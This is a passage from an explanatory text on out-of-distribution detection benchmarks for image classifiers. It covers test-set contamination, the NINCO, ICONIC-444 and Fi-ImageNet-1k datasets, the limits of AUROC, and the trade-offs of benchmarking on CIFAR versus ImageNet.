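Some test sets of larger photographs have a contamination problem far worse than the disputed pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the popular test sets of supposedly unseen classes for ImageNet-1K. They found ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from one scene collection and in 57% of those from a collection of plant, animal and fungus species.

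Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 images from 64 unseen classes. They checked every image by eye and removed any that showed one of the thousand known classes, even in part. They also recommend reporting results class by class, because a detector that does well on average can still fail on particular classes. Their best detector on average used the Mahalanobis distance on a pre-trained ViT. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which most people can tell from bagels.

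ICONIC-444, a collection of objects photographed in a sorting machine, controls for the image source as well as the labels. Krumpl and colleagues built four classification tasks from it, ranging from 7 classes of almond products to 324 foods, and tested 22 scores. GRAM, which compares correlations among features in several layers with those in the training images, performed best, with an average AUROC of 95.5%. With the standard CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is only 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

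Krumpl and colleagues think the uniform pictures give each class more regular features, which suits scores like GRAM. If so, the result should apply to pictures from other factory cameras but not to holiday photographs. Even in the factory setting, GRAM is far from reliable, since it let through 36% of the unseen foods at a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar objects.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its unseen images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 to any known class. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image search, a language model's description and examples of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept 655 images that showed an identifiable object from outside the thousand classes.

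This setup matches the image source even more closely than the CIFAR pair does, because the unseen and familiar images were selected the same way. It also makes the test very hard. For the network EVA02-L, even the best of 21 scores accepted 65.0% of the unseen images at the 95% cut-off, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images. No combination of network and detector in the study accepted less than 51%.

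The set is too small for fine comparisons, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 48 points. How the images were selected matters more than how many there are. When ImageNet was built, human checkers accepted every one of these images under the wrong label, so the benchmark includes cases like the pickup truck and leaves out cases like the oak trees. It measures how detectors handle the hardest images but doesn't show how often a user will meet them.

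### What people infer from the score

A high AUROC shows that a network's confidence is usually lower on unseen images than on familiar ones. It does not show that the network can recognize which images are unfamiliar. As the BiT results showed, a network may have features that distinguish an unseen class without its confidence reflecting them. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that, like CLIP, compare pictures with text. When the models had only the thousand known class names, they accepted 77.8% of the unseen images as known on average, even with the best ordinary scores. The figure fell to 13.8% after the researchers added the correct names of the unseen classes, so the models could tell most of the unseen objects from the known ones, but only when given the names.

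A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that confidence is safe to act on. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, a score called ViM had an AUROC of 93.6% on non-food objects such as glass and stones. If a food company set the cut-off to keep 99% of its good food, to avoid waste, ViM would let through 57% of the non-food objects.

A strict enough cut-off can make the accepted answers fairly safe, but it also rejects many familiar images. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 from unseen classes, an MSP cut-off that catches 95% of the unseen images accepts about 4,650 images, of which only 5 show unseen classes. Someone must deal with the other 5,350, nearly all of them from familiar classes. If half of the incoming images showed unseen classes, nearly 10% of the images accepted at the same cut-off would too. Neither figure includes familiar images that the classifier labels wrongly. *OpenOOD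 v1.5* adds that attackers can easily fool existing detectors, which no test on ordinary photographs would reveal.

A low detection score does not necessarily mean that a network is badly calibrated. People normally measure calibration on familiar classes, and a network can be well calibrated on those but still fail to detect new ones. The networks of Krumpl and colleagues were between 93% and 96% accurate, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average. Yet MSP accepted 69% of the unseen foods at the 95% cut-off. Improving calibration may not help detection. *RankOOD* compiles figures in which temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, changes MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 87.19% to 87.17%.

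*COOkeD* (2025) notes that the change in appearance makes far-OOD images easier to distinguish, so it is more reasonable to expect a detector that passes a near-OOD test to pass a far-OOD test. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, 33 of the 35 methods in the *RankOOD* compilation have a higher average AUROC on the far sets than on the near ones.

Some individual results break the pattern. MCD, a method that trains on outliers, scores 89.88% on CIFAR-100 and 84.22% on handwritten digits. To catch 95% of the unseen images, it also flags 34% of familiar images when tested against CIFAR-100 and 62% when tested against the digits. RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features, scores 77.98% on CIFAR-100 and 68.15% on house numbers, though its house-number results vary a lot between training runs. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, 17 of the 35 methods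 have a higher average on the near sets than on the far ones.

Detectors can fail worst on images that a person would find easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey pictures, like those a broken or covered camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance did well on NINCO overall but accepted every plain picture as familiar, while MSP rejected them all. In the sorting-machine experiments, the maximum logit's average AUROC fell from 78% on unseen foods to 69% on unrelated photographs, including landscapes and textures. Detectors therefore still need to be tested on easy images, even after a near-OOD test.

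### Whether to keep using the test

Much of the test's popularity comes from convenience. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them. They attribute the popularity of such small collections to how quickly experiments run. In the timings reported in *RankOOD*, one pass through the training data with LogitNorm takes about 8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 6,600 seconds on ImageNet-1K. At 200 passes, that is 28 minutes compared with 15 days.

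CIFAR-10 experiments are also easier to repeat because they need little computation. A student with a single graphics card can check a published result in an afternoon. *OpenOOD v1.5* averages three training runs for each method on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it has only one run per method, and no results for some methods that need a lot of computation.

Recalcati and colleagues object that small, low-resolution collections don't represent real applications. They built a benchmark from scene photographs and ImageNet, sorted the unseen classes by how close they were in meaning to the known ones, and found that more realistic tests changed the ranking of methods. The ImageNet-1K results support their objection. ASH ranks 16th of the 19 scores on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet-1K, so a research group that tested only the better half of the CIFAR-10 scores on ImageNet-1K would have dropped it.

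That is a strong reason to stop using the CIFAR pair to choose detectors for other systems, but a weaker reason to abandon the test altogether. Few other pairs of image collections differ so little apart from their classes, and a researcher can change one part of the training, repeat the training several times and see whether confidence on leopards changes. The experiments on logit length and on the order of the wrong classes depended on this kind of comparison.

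ImageNet-200 looks like a better compromise for choosing among methods. Its ranking of the same 19 scores has a correlation of 0.83 with the ImageNet-1K ranking, and training takes roughly a sixth of the time. Some of that agreement arises because the two benchmarks share 200 classes and use the same unseen images.
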